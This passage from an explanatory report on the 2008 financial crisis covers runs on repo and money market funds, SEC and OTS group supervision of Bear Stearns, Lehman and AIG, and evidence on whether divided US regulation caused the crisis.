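But tri-party lenders did run on one borrower, the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman had 69 tri-party lenders on September 8, 2008, 41 on September 12, and 16 on September 15, the day it filed for bankruptcy. The haircuts on its collateral stayed close to those of other large dealers until the last few days. These lenders mostly stopped lending instead of asking for more collateral. That is harder on a borrower because it may lose all its funding overnight.

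*Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) covers money funds and securities lenders, firms that lend out stocks and bonds and reinvest the cash they take as collateral. Before the crisis, their repo lending financed only about 4% of privately issued asset-backed securities, while asset-backed commercial paper financed 23%. From mid-2007 to mid-2009, this repo lending fell by $182 billion and asset-backed commercial paper by $662 billion. Asset-backed commercial paper also shrank first, in the summer of 2007, while repo against these securities kept growing until early 2008.

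On this evidence, the larger run was on the conduits, whose sponsors were mostly commercial banks that were supervised and subject to capital rules. The loss of repo was still serious for the dealers that relied most on private collateral. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that this loss was concentrated at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup.

Gorton, Metrick and Ross replied in *Who Ran on Repo?* (2020) that money funds were the wrong lenders to study. Net repo funding for banks and dealers fell by $914 billion between mid-2007 and early 2009, more than half of the total. Over the same period, money funds increased their repo lending from $435 billion to $578 billion as investors moved cash into them from other short-term debt. Reported lending from abroad dropped from $519 billion to $53 billion.

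Much of the remaining decline appears only as a discrepancy in the Federal Reserve's statistics. Borrowers reported $632 billion more repo than lenders did in mid-2007, but only $63 billion more by early 2009. Gorton and colleagues infer that hedge funds and other lenders that did not report to American regulators had withdrawn. A 2004 industry survey supports this, since it found that repo outside the tri-party market was about three times as large as repo within it, and that money funds made up only 2% of the outside portion. There is strong evidence that repo shrank sharply but weaker evidence about who withdrew, because the latter rests largely on this discrepancy and regulators had no better figures at the time.

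### The failure of the Reserve Primary Fund

Money market funds had been in trouble for a year before one failed. Many held asset-backed commercial paper, and after the panic of August 2007 at least 44 funds needed material support from their sponsors, who had no legal obligation to provide it.

The Reserve Primary Fund, the flagship of the firm that had started the money fund industry, had about $62 billion of assets when Lehman went bankrupt, including $785 million of Lehman's debt. The fund could not meet all redemption requests on September 15, and its share price fell below a dollar on September 16, according to the SEC (2009). It was only the second money fund to break the buck, after a small one in 1994.

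The Lehman debt made up less than 1.3% of the fund, so writing it down to zero should have lowered the share price by a little over a cent. The price instead fell to 97 cents because the fund had promised a full dollar a share to everyone who asked to leave before that afternoon, which left the remaining investors with the whole loss. The fund's assets had dropped by more than 60% in two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Money market fund ‘breaks the buck’ on Lehman IOUs* (2008). If about $25 billion was left, a loss of $785 million comes to roughly 3 cents a share.

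The fund then delayed redemptions. A court later ordered it to distribute its remaining money in proportion to investors' holdings. By 2010, investors had recovered more than 98 cents on the dollar. The SEC accused the fund's two top executives of fraud for withholding facts from investors during the run. In 2012, a jury cleared both executives of fraud but found one negligent.

Most investors lost little in the end, but they could not withdraw money they had treated as cash. That week, investors withdrew about $300 billion from other "prime" funds, which lend to companies and banks, and many moved the money to funds that held government debt. Prime funds then bought little commercial paper, so sound companies struggled to borrow for payrolls and supplies.

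### A guarantee without a premium

On September 19 the Treasury offered to guarantee money fund shares that investors already held. It backed the offer with up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to manage the value of the dollar. Participating funds paid fees, but none had paid for protection before the crisis. The guarantee ended a year later, and the Treasury paid no claims.

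The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks so they could buy asset-backed commercial paper from money funds. The loans reached about $150 billion within two weeks, and the Federal Reserve bore the risk of loss on the paper. In October it set up a facility to buy new commercial paper from companies and banks. Together these measures gave money funds rough equivalents of deposit insurance and the discount window, and the run stopped.

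In October 2008, Congress barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. Gorton and Metrick doubted that the government could convince anyone it would not rescue the funds again. They wanted each fund to choose between becoming a narrow bank that paid for insurance and letting its share price move with the market.

### Three rounds of SEC rules

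The SEC's first reforms, in 2010, kept the one-dollar share price and made funds hold safer assets. Taxable funds had to keep at least 10% of their assets in cash, Treasury securities or other assets they could turn into cash within a day, and at least 30% in assets they could turn into cash within a week. The average maturity of a fund's holdings could not exceed 60 days, down from 90. These rules reduced the chance of a loss, but if one occurred, investors still had the same reason to withdraw before others did.

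SEC Chairman Mary Schapiro wanted to go further than the 2010 rules and require money market funds to have either a floating share price or a capital buffer with limits on withdrawals. She dropped the plan in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners would not support it. Some of them wanted evidence on how the 2010 rules had worked, and the fund industry had lobbied hard against the plan.

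The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that could make recommendations to the SEC but not write its rules, took up the matter that November. It put three options out for comment:

- a floating share price;
- a capital buffer of up to 1% of assets, with 3% of a larger investor's money held back for 30 days after a withdrawal;
- a buffer of 3% combined with other safeguards.

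The SEC proposed its own plan in 2013 and adopted a version of it by three votes to two in July 2014. The council's pressure probably helped revive the subject, but the final rules included none of the capital buffers the council had proposed.

Under the 2014 rules, prime funds for institutions had to let their share price float from October 2016. Funds for individuals and funds that held government debt could keep their price fixed at one dollar a share. A prime fund's board could also charge up to 2% on withdrawals, or block them for up to ten business days, if assets the fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total. Investors moved about $1 trillion from prime funds to government funds before the deadline.

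The pandemic first seriously tested the rules in March 2020. Investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds within two weeks, despite the floating price. The power to block withdrawals seems to have made the run worse. As a fund's liquid assets neared the 30% line, investors tried to get out before its board could act, even though no fund used the power. Funds also had reason to keep their cash and sell long-term assets, just when buyers were scarce. The Federal Reserve again lent banks money to buy assets from money funds, and the withdrawals slowed.

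In July 2023 the SEC removed funds' power to block withdrawals and the link between fees and the 30% line. It raised the minimum share of assets that a fund must be able to turn into cash to 25% within a day and 50% within a week. Institutional prime funds must also charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund in a day, unless that cost is trivial. This fee addresses the incentive that the Reserve Primary Fund's investors had to leave, since those who leave no longer pass the cost to those who stay. The fee requirement took effect in October 2024, and several large prime funds closed or became government funds before then.

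Repo changed less. The New York Fed pressed the two tri-party clearing banks to lend dealers less during the day, but US regulators have not adopted the general minimum haircuts that Gorton and Metrick proposed. Evidence from Copeland and colleagues weakens the case for such minimums, since tri-party haircuts hardly changed and a minimum would not have kept Lehman's lenders from leaving.

The 2023 rules still govern money funds in 2026, and no fund has to hold capital or buy insurance. Most of the industry's money is now in government funds, which are much safer than prime funds because they lend to the Treasury or against government-backed collateral. But the demand that created shadow banking remains. In 2013 the New York Fed publicized researchers' warning that reform had done little to stop large pools of institutional cash from forming outside banks. Money fund assets have since grown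 from less than $3 trillion to more than $7 trillion in 2025.

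## Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, AIG and their group supervisors

The securities dealers that lost their funding in 2008 belonged to much larger corporate groups. A group such as Lehman Brothers could own a thousand subsidiaries, including foreign firms, investment advisers and small savings institutions. The SEC supervised the American dealers but had no legal authority over the rest of each group. A sound dealer could fail because its parent company or an affiliate had taken too much risk.

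The Federal Reserve was the group supervisor of any company that owned an ordinary commercial bank, but the big investment banks and insurers had avoided owning such a bank. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made it easier for banks, securities firms and insurers to combine, but it did not require every financial group to have a supervisor, and the pressure for them to have one came from Europe.

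### A European rule and a voluntary program

In 2002 the European Union adopted a directive on financial conglomerates. It required national authorities to check whether the foreign parent of a European firm faced supervision "equivalent" to Europe's own, according to IWCFC and CEBS (2008), two committees of European supervisors. A group that failed the check could face extra capital charges or have to put its European business under a separate holding company.

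The US investment banks Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns had no obvious group supervisor. Any of them could have bought a small bank and come under the Federal Reserve. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division from 2006 to 2009, says in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2021) that they did not want to. They may have expected stricter supervision, and the Federal Reserve would also have limited the nonfinancial businesses they could own.

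The SEC created an alternative in 2004, the Consolidated Supervised Entities program. No statute let the SEC supervise a dealer's parent, but it could write rules on the "financial responsibility" of dealers, so it offered large dealers an exemption from its standard capital rule if their parents agreed to supervision. The SEC's final rule, *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), notes that some commenters doubted the agency's authority to do this. A parent that joined had to report on its finances, set up controls on risk across the group and let the SEC examine it, but it could leave the program.

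About 25 people ran the program until Bear Stearns failed. Thirteen of them monitored the firms in teams of three, mainly by meeting with the firms' own risk managers. Another seven carried out inspections.

### The capital method and the liquidity rule

Under the standard rule, a dealer subtracts a fixed percentage of each security's value from its capital, to allow for a fall in price. The program let dealers use their own models to estimate possible losses instead. A model calculated "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The dealer then subtracted at least three times that amount from its capital.

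Suppose a dealer has $10 billion of capital and owns $20 billion of shares. A fixed deduction of 15% of the shares' value reduces its capital by $3 billion, to $7 billion. If the dealer's model estimates value at risk of $400 million, the deduction is only $1.2 billion, and the dealer can report $8.8 billion of capital without raising new capital. As a safeguard, a dealer had to notify the SEC if its capital before these deductions fell below $5 billion.

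The parent company reported a separate ratio under the Basel standards, the international capital rules for banks. This ratio compares a firm's capital with its assets but counts safer assets for less. The SEC expected a ratio of at least 10%, the level at which the Federal Reserve considered a bank holding company well capitalized. A group can meet that standard with very little capital. If it has $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, its assets are 33 times its capital, but its Basel ratio is 12% if regulators consider most of those assets safe and count the $100 as only $25.

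The program's liquidity rule required each parent to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a year without unsecured loans. Under agreements with Britain's financial regulator, four of the groups had to hold at least $10 billion, and Bear Stearns, the smallest, $5 billion. The rule assumed that lenders would keep lending against good collateral.

### Bear Stearns met the standards and failed

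Bear Stearns joined the program in November 2005 with a large and growing portfolio of mortgage securities. Two hedge funds it managed collapsed in June 2007. The firm then built up its liquid assets from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, four times what the SEC required.

In the week of March 10, Bear Stearns's lenders refused to renew even loans backed by securities from government-sponsored mortgage companies. The New York Fed lent the firm money through JPMorgan Chase on March 14, and JPMorgan agreed to buy it two days later. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the program's capital and liquidity standards throughout.

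Sirri told Congress that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalized securities firm with good assets (ThinkAdvisor, 2009). But Bear Stearns had considered a similar scenario. In late 2006 it began lining up lenders who would commit in advance to lend against collateral. It also tested whether it could survive 60 days without assuming that secured loans would always be available. The program's test was less demanding on this point than the firm's own.

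The SEC Office of Inspector General's audit *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) criticized the liquidity rule and also found that SEC staff knew Bear Stearns' mortgage holdings sometimes exceeded its internal limits but did not try to reduce the holdings. Staff also knew that the firm's risk managers had at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities and worked too close to the traders they were meant to check. The SEC approved four of the five investment banks for the program before finishing its inspections of them. The trading and markets division took over inspections of the parent companies in March 2007 and had not completed any by mid-September 2008.

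The audit also disputed the SEC's view that Bear Stearns had enough capital and lacked only cash. The yield on one of the firm's ten-year bonds had risen from 3.62 percentage points above the Treasury rate at issue to 4.60 points above it by March 2008, a sign that investors doubted the firm could repay. Albert Kyle, the economist the inspector general had hired, argued that Bear Stearns could have lowered its borrowing costs by raising more capital. The firm instead shifted from unsecured to secured loans. Kyle found no evidence that SEC staff had pressed it to raise capital before March 2008.

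SEC Chairman Christopher Cox endorsed all 26 of the audit's recommendations. He thought the main flaw was the lack of a legal mandate and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". The trading and markets division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it but called the audit fundamentally flawed. It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or Bear Stearns' executives, and had treated a run by secured lenders as a shortage of capital. It compared its rules to a ten-foot levee that was hit by a fifteen-foot storm surge, when international standards required only eight feet. The SEC Office of Inspector General replied that its auditors had consulted the division's managers, including senior officials, throughout the audit, and that the division had not answered two sets of questions.

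The division also wrote that it had always believed it could order a dealer or its parent to raise capital or shrink. Sirri, who led the division at the time, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability in 2021 that the SEC could not have stopped a parent company from borrowing more. The program's design helps reconcile the two statements, because the SEC could attach conditions to a firm's exemption but had little means of enforcing them except to withdraw it. Threatening to do so would have been serious in 2006, when a firm without a group supervisor risked its European business, but useless during a run.

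Lack of legal power therefore explains only part of the failure at Bear Stearns. The SEC had bargaining power while the firm's mortgage portfolio was growing but made little use of it. The misjudgment about secured lending probably mattered more, since an agency with full statutory powers could have written the same liquidity rule. The audit did not try to establish what caused the collapse. More capital would have helped if it had reassured lenders, but nobody can say how much capital they would have wanted.

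### Did the 2004 rule lift a 12-to-1 limit?

A simpler account of the failures became popular in 2008. ProPublica reported that in 2004 the SEC had exempted the big investment banks from a limit on their debt, and that their debt then soared. The account drew on an article by Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC's trading and markets division, who wrote that the old rule had limited dealers' debt to about 12 times their capital. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder repeated the claim.

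The SEC had a rule of this kind, but it did not bind these firms. Under the rule's basic method, a dealer's debts, as the rule defined them, could not exceed 15 times its net capital, and the dealer had to warn the SEC at 12 times. Most of the dealers that used this method were small. From 1975, large dealers could instead hold net capital of at least 2% of what their customers owed them. Under that method, a dealer whose customers owed it $10 billion needed $200 million of net capital, and no ratio limited its total debt. The SEC's trading and markets division said in its reply to the audit that the investment banks' dealers had used the 2% method before 2004.

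Neither method applied to parent companies, but most leverage figures quoted for the investment banks, such as 33 to 1 for Bear Stearns, are for the whole group. Even the inspector general's audit confused the two levels. It described the old 15-to-1 limit on dealers, noted that the new program had no such limit, and concluded that Bear Stearns was highly leveraged "as a result".

GAO reported in 2009 that neither the groups nor their dealers had faced an explicit leverage limit before or after 2004. It also found that three of the four groups it compared had asset-to-equity ratios of at least 28 to 1 at the end of 1998, higher than at the end of 2006. Bear Stearns, the fifth group, was also above 28 to 1 in 1998. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012) likewise notes that the investment banks' leverage was as high in 1997 and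 1998 as just before the crisis. The financial economist Andrew Lo, quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012), also concluded that the amendment had not changed the firms' leverage restrictions.

The 2004 rule did, however, let dealers count more of their capital towards the formal minimum by reducing deductions, which the SEC had expected to fall "substantially". Sirri's statement that the rule did not change the capital dealers had to hold is therefore true only of the minimum itself. SEC staff told GAO that dealers generally did not use this freedom to take larger positions. Officials at one investment bank said its dealer's deductions had fallen, but attributed the group's higher leverage to market conditions and business opportunities. The 1998 figures show that the old rule permitted high leverage, but they do not rule out that the new rule contributed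 to the rise after 2004.

A better-founded criticism is that the SEC could have asked for a leverage limit in return for the exemption. It chose not to, partly because a simple limit treats all assets as equally risky and encourages firms to move assets off their books. Despite these drawbacks, the Federal Reserve used a leverage standard for bank holding companies. To count as well capitalized, a company generally needed capital of at least 4% of its assets, a maximum asset-to-capital ratio of 25 to 1. Bear Stearns would probably have missed this standard.

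### Lehman Brothers had two group supervisors

Lehman and Merrill Lynch each owned a thrift, as did AIG, according to Digital Insurance's *AIG Bailout*. That made them thrift holding companies, which came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the federal agency that chartered and supervised savings institutions. The OTS had statutory power to take enforcement action against such companies and their subsidiaries. But Sirri says the OTS did not supervise the investment banks' wider risks in practice. The SEC supervised those risks, although no statute gave it the authority to do so.

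In March 2007, GAO asked the two agencies to settle who was accountable for these groups, and they were still discussing it when Lehman failed eighteen months later.

After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC pressed the four remaining investment banks to hold more liquid assets and borrow for longer periods. It also invited examiners from the New York Fed to review their funding. On September 10, 2008, Lehman told investors that it had $41 billion of liquid assets. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, later found that on September 12 Lehman could readily have turned less than $2 billion of this into cash. Much of the rest was already serving as collateral at the banks that cleared its trades.

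Valukas also found that Lehman had exceeded its own risk limits with the SEC's knowledge. In mid-2008, it temporarily removed about $50 billion of assets from its balance sheet by booking repo loans as sales, which made its leverage look lower to investors. The SEC and the New York Fed knew the danger of a run but did not get Lehman to hold enough usable cash. They mostly failed to check its cash and insist on changes, though the unclear division of authority probably contributed. Stronger supervision that summer might not have saved the firm, because Lehman had already made the property investments that caused many of its losses.

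Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. On September 21, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. Cox ended the SEC's program that month because the five investment banks in it had all failed, found a buyer or moved to another supervisor.

### A small savings bank and a trillion-dollar parent

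AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, received a federal savings bank charter in 1999, and the bank opened in 2000. The bank eventually had $1.1 billion of assets, about 0.1% of the group's $1 trillion. Because AIG owned it, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was responsible for supervising the whole group. In January 2007, the European authorities accepted the OTS as an equivalent supervisor, which gave it standing abroad but no new powers in the United States.

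Dinallo (2009), in *New York Insurance Chief Dinallo’s U.S. Senate Testimony on AIG*, argued that AIG could "select" its main regulator by acquiring a thrift. Dinallo headed New York's insurance department, so he had reason to direct attention to a federal agency. A thrift also had commercial uses, so acquiring one does not by itself prove that AIG was looking for a lenient supervisor.

Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, more clearly chose its supervisor. The OCC supervised its national bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In March 2007 Countrywide converted the bank to a thrift, which brought both under the OTS. The OCC and the OTS relied largely on fees from the firms they supervised, so each had a financial reason to keep large firms content. But the switch cannot explain Countrywide's collapse, because the company had made most of its bad loans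 before then. Bank of America agreed to buy Countrywide in January 2008.

### How AIG ran out of cash

Two parts of AIG drained its cash. One was AIG Financial Products, a derivatives subsidiary that sold credit default swaps. These contracts compensate the buyer if a borrower or a bundle of loans defaults. The subsidiary had no insurance licence, and no state regulated it. AIG, which had the top credit rating, guaranteed all of the subsidiary's contracts, so buyers treated its promises as equal to AIG's own.

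The most damaging swaps covered securities backed largely by subprime mortgages. They required AIG to pay for defaults only after other investors had absorbed the first losses, so AIG and the rating agencies considered them very safe. AIG stopped writing them in December 2005 because lending standards were falling, but by then it had about $80 billion of obligations and commitments.

Many of the contracts also required AIG to post collateral if the securities fell in price or its own credit rating dropped. If securities worth $1 billion lost 30% of their market value, a buyer might demand up to $300 million in cash, even if no borrower had missed a payment. AIG had posted about $16.5 billion by the summer of 2008.

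The other drain was securities lending by AIG's insurance companies. They lent bonds in exchange for cash, and AIG had to repay the cash or renew the loans every two weeks on average. Most firms in this business keep the cash in short-term debt, but AIG put much of it into long-term mortgage securities. The program held $90 billion of assets at its peak. If AIG had lent a bond for $100 in cash and bought a mortgage security that was now worth $70, it had to find the missing $30 elsewhere when the borrower returned the bond.

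On September 15, the rating agencies downgraded AIG, and its swap contracts required still more collateral. The derivatives subsidiary needed about $32 billion over the next fifteen days. On September 16, the New York Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80% in the company. In October, the New York Fed offered up to $37.8 billion more to support the securities-lending program. Total commitments from the Federal Reserve and the Treasury reached about $182 billion in 2009. By the end of 2012, the government had recovered its money, with a gain of almost $23 billion.

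In *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, Finn (2010), a regional director of the OTS, told the congressional panel reviewing the bailouts that a shortage of cash, not capital, had caused AIG's crisis. His account fits the events of September 2008, but AIG lost $99 billion that year, slightly more than its equity at the start of the year. Forced sales and collapsing markets enlarged the losses, so the shortages of cash and capital are hard to separate.

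### What AIG's supervisors saw

State insurance departments, led by New York's and Pennsylvania's, supervised AIG's American insurers. They had no authority over the derivatives subsidiary, but they did have authority over the securities-lending program, the other half of the crisis, because it belonged to the insurers. Finn testified that the insurers' regulators had approved the agreements governing the program's investments.

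Supervisors in more than 100 countries oversaw other parts of the group. From 2006 the OTS met every year with foreign supervisors and state insurance regulators to discuss AIG and question its managers. European bank supervisors also saw AIG through the banks they oversaw, because many of its swaps let those banks hold less capital against loans. At the end of 2007, these swaps covered about $379 billion of debt. They caused little of AIG's loss, but many European banks were relying on the same subsidiary to honor them.

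The OTS was the only agency responsible for the whole group, and it examined the derivatives subsidiary. In March 2006 it reported weaknesses in the subsidiary's stress tests, accounting and credit risk management to AIG's board. In early 2007 it recommended that AIG revisit the assumptions in its models, and in March 2008 it downgraded the group's supervisory rating. But the first of these reports reached the board three months after AIG stopped writing the mortgage swaps. From then on, a supervisor could at most have made the company set aside cash or buy protection of its own.

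The OTS took firmer action over the savings bank. In June 2007 it found that the bank had failed to control an affiliate that handled its mortgage lending, and it made AIG set aside $128 million for the borrowers. In September 2008 it restricted dealings between the savings bank and the rest of the group to protect depositors. Finn stressed that Congress had written the law on thrift holding companies to protect thrifts, not their parents. This explains the agency's priorities, but it is a weaker excuse for the result. GAO found that the OTS could take formal action against a holding company and its subsidiaries, and that it expected each group to hold enough capital for its risks, though it set no minimum ratio.

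The OTS also misunderstood the danger. Until June 2007, AIG's models showed only a remote possibility of losses on the swaps, even in the worst case. But the models gave little warning that AIG might need cash long before anyone knew how many mortgages would default. Scott Polakoff, the agency's acting director, told the Senate in 2009 that the OTS had not fully assessed the possible effects of falling prices or a downgrade of AIG, and that it bore some responsibility, according to a press report reproduced by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

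At the derivatives subsidiary, this misunderstanding explains more than any gap in the agency's powers does, since a supervisor has little reason to use its powers against a risk it considers remote. No agency regulated the swaps, because Congress had exempted them in 2000. Group supervision was therefore the only direct federal check on the subsidiary, and the OTS, which was responsible for it, specialized in savings institutions. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the OTS and moved supervision of its holding companies to the Federal Reserve in July 2011.

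## Did divided regulation cause the 2008 crisis?

By abolishing the OTS, Congress dealt with one weak supervisor. Many critics went further and blamed the division of American regulation itself. Their charge combines three claims, which predict different things:

- Division left important activities with no regulator. If so, the worst losses should have come from firms and products outside every agency's perimeter.
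- Division let firms pick lenient supervisors. If so, supervisors must have judged similar banks differently, and the firms that did most damage should have chosen the softer ones.
- Division hid the whole picture, because each agency saw only its own part. If so, a country with a single regulator should have seen the danger sooner.

### The Inquiry Commission's three answers

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the crisis. In January 2011, its ten members issued a majority report and two dissents. Hennessey's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission op-ed* lists the six members who supported the majority report, all appointed by Democratic leaders. One was Brooksley Born, whose 1998 effort to regulate swaps had failed.

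The majority accepted all three claims to some degree. It described gaps in the oversight of shadow banking and private derivatives, and "a race to the weakest supervisor" among firms that could choose their regulator. It also found that officials had no clear view of the system. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to learn what exposures the firm's derivatives had created.

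But the majority rejected the idea that regulators had lacked power. Its prime example was the Federal Reserve, the only body that could have set prudent standards for the whole mortgage market. A 1994 law let the Fed ban unfair practices by any mortgage lender, whatever its charter, but it issued no broad rules until July 2008. The Fed could therefore have regulated the lending at the root of the crisis even though oversight was divided among several agencies.

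*Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, by three of the four Republican appointees (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas), lists ten causes, and the division of regulation is not among them. In *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2011) called each of the ten necessary and all ten together sufficient. The dissenters relied heavily on the fact that large financial firms also failed in Iceland, Spain, Germany and Britain, under different supervisors and in many cases stricter rules. A feature unique to American regulation cannot easily explain those failures, so the dissenters gave more weight to weak international standards for capital and liquidity.

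The foreign failures are good evidence that a country could have a banking crisis without America's divided system, but weaker evidence that division did no harm in the United States. Several German banks got into trouble because they had bought American mortgage securities, so their losses came partly from the American collapse. The three dissenters also thought ineffective supervision had contributed to the failures of AIG and Countrywide.

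Wallison (2011), in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement*, blamed federal housing policy for the crisis. In his account, the government pressed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and insured banks to lend to lower-income borrowers, and lending standards fell as these institutions competed for them. He put the number of subprime and other risky loans at 27 million, half of all American mortgages, and argued that the crisis would not have happened without these loans.

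His figure came from a colleague, Edward Pinto, whose findings the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called false. The total depends on which loans count as risky, and Pinto put loans with very different records into one category. The commission's majority compared borrowers with low credit scores at the end of 2008. Among those whose loans Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed, 6.2% were seriously behind on their payments, compared with 28.3% of those whose loans private firms had turned into securities.

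Wallison's argument about regulation holds despite this objection. He conceded that the SEC had supervised the investment banks poorly, but pointed out that many banks and thrifts also failed despite a strict 1991 law. The Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup as a group, for example, and the OCC supervised its main bank, but Citigroup still needed $45 billion of government capital and a guarantee on about $300 billion of assets.

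The economist John Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve fed the housing bubble by keeping interest rates too low in the early 2000s. Alan Greenspan replied that overnight rates have little effect on thirty-year mortgage rates. Hennessey and colleagues thought that monetary policy might have amplified the bubble, but that savings from Asia and the oil producers and investors' growing appetite for risk mattered more. Cheap credit helps explain why house prices rose in several countries at once, but not why some lenders had enough capital and stable funding to survive the fall. Supervisors can influence both capital and funding.

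### State and federal examiners at the same bank

Because banks choose their charters, it is hard to test whether some supervisors are more lenient than others. If the banks under one supervisor fail more often, the supervisor may be lax, or weak banks may have sought it out. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using an existing rule that assigns examiners by the calendar.

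Under a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors usually take turns examining a state-chartered bank, every 12 or 18 months, if it is fairly small and in good health. The bank does not choose when the federal examiners come, so on average its condition should be no worse at their examinations than at the state's. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, known as CAMELS, that covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The economists compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

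Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse; state examiners made the rest. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, so they undid some of the federal downgrades. The average effect looks small because most examinations left the rating unchanged. A first federal examination worsened the rating by about 0.07 points, and the next state examination improved it by about 0.05.

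Banks also behaved differently after federal examinations, reporting more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, though their lending grew no more slowly. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before federal examiners were due. If those adjustments improved their ratings, the true difference between the examiners is larger than the measured one.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at what happened to the banks later, since a harsher examiner is not necessarily a better one. A bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5, when the gap between its past federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. States with relatively lenient examiners also had more bank failures. These results are less certain than the rating gap itself, because no calendar rule decided which states would be lenient. The economists added that the best rate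 of bank trouble is above zero, since an economy needs some risk-taking.

The gap widened where local unemployment was high, which suggests that state examiners were reluctant to be strict with banks when the local economy was weak. It was also wider in states that spent a smaller share of their budget on training. The economists found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks.

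CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected in a letter about an earlier draft that state and federal examiners share their findings and often agree on ratings. But such cooperation should narrow the gap, so it cannot easily explain why one exists. The association's point about scale was stronger, because the failure of small banks did not destabilize the financial system, and regulators never classed any of the largest rescued banks as a problem. In 1996, when the rotation data begin, the average bank in the sample had $95 million in assets if the FDIC supervised it and $160 million if the Federal Reserve did. Washington Mutual, a thrift whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, had about $300 billion.

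The rotation is therefore strong evidence that supervisors applied the same rating scale differently, but it cannot show that large firms shopped for leniency, because banks in the rotation could not choose their next examiner. Some separate evidence does suggest shopping. More new banks opened in or moved to states with relatively lenient examiners. Countrywide also moved to the OTS after the OCC looked harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve criticized one of its riskier types of mortgage, though the move came too late to explain Countrywide's collapse.

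A comparable test on bigger banks came in 2014, when the euro area moved supervision of its largest banks from national authorities to the European Central Bank. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, found that the change reduced lending to the riskiest firms. They attributed this more to the central supervisor's larger and better-qualified staff than to its distance from national interests.

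### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain had a single financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). It supervised Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that raised most of its funding by selling mortgage securities and borrowing in the money markets, and less than a quarter from ordinary savers. The FSA was not prevented from seeing this by any division of responsibility between agencies. In June 2007 it allowed the bank to use its own models to calculate its capital requirement. Northern Rock expected to need less capital as a result and promptly raised its dividend.

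The markets that the British bank Northern Rock depended on froze in August 2007. On September 14, savers queued outside its branches after learning that it had asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. The government nationalized it the following February. The Financial Services Authority's own review found that its supervisors had kept poor records of meetings and had allowed three years between full assessments of the bank.

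The British system was not fully unified, however. The FSA supervised banks but relied on the Bank of England to lend to them. A parliamentary committee complained that nobody had clearly been in charge during the run. Britain later returned bank supervision to the Bank of England, according to VoxEU. Better coordination might have calmed the run, but the FSA had misjudged Northern Rock's funding well before any coordination was needed.

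Australia has had two main financial regulators since 1998: the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the solvency of banks and insurers, and a separate agency for conduct and disclosure. Many reformers admired this design, and no large Australian bank failed in 2008. However, the design had been in place for nearly three years when HIH, a large insurer, collapsed in 2001 with a shortfall of about A$5 billion. An official inquiry criticized APRA for reacting too slowly. APRA then became stricter, but the two-agency structure stayed the same, so the structure alone cannot explain the better result in 2008. Australian banks also held few subprime loans, Chinese demand supported the economy, and the government guaranteed deposits and bank borrowing in October 2008.

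Canada is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that divided regulation caused the crisis. It had no national securities regulator, only thirteen provincial and territorial ones, yet none of its banks failed. A single federal office supervised the big banks, which owned the main securities dealers. It usually capped the banks' assets at 20 times their capital, while American investment banks had no such group-wide limit.

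Canada did have a regulatory gap, and a run occurred there. Nonbank firms had sponsored conduits that sold about C$32 billion of asset-backed commercial paper. The bank supervisor did not oversee these firms, and provincial rules exempted highly rated short-term debt from the usual disclosure. The market froze in August 2007, and investors had to wait until January 2009 to exchange their paper for longer-term notes. The gap hurt these investors badly, but well-capitalized banks kept the run from becoming a national banking crisis.

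Larger comparisons do not favour unification either. Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, found that countries that had unified their supervisors or improved supervisory governance (supervisors' independence and accountability) had less resilient economies in the crisis. The published version, Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), used data from 102 countries. According to VoxEU, the crisis severely affected 11 of the 15 countries with the best governance scores.

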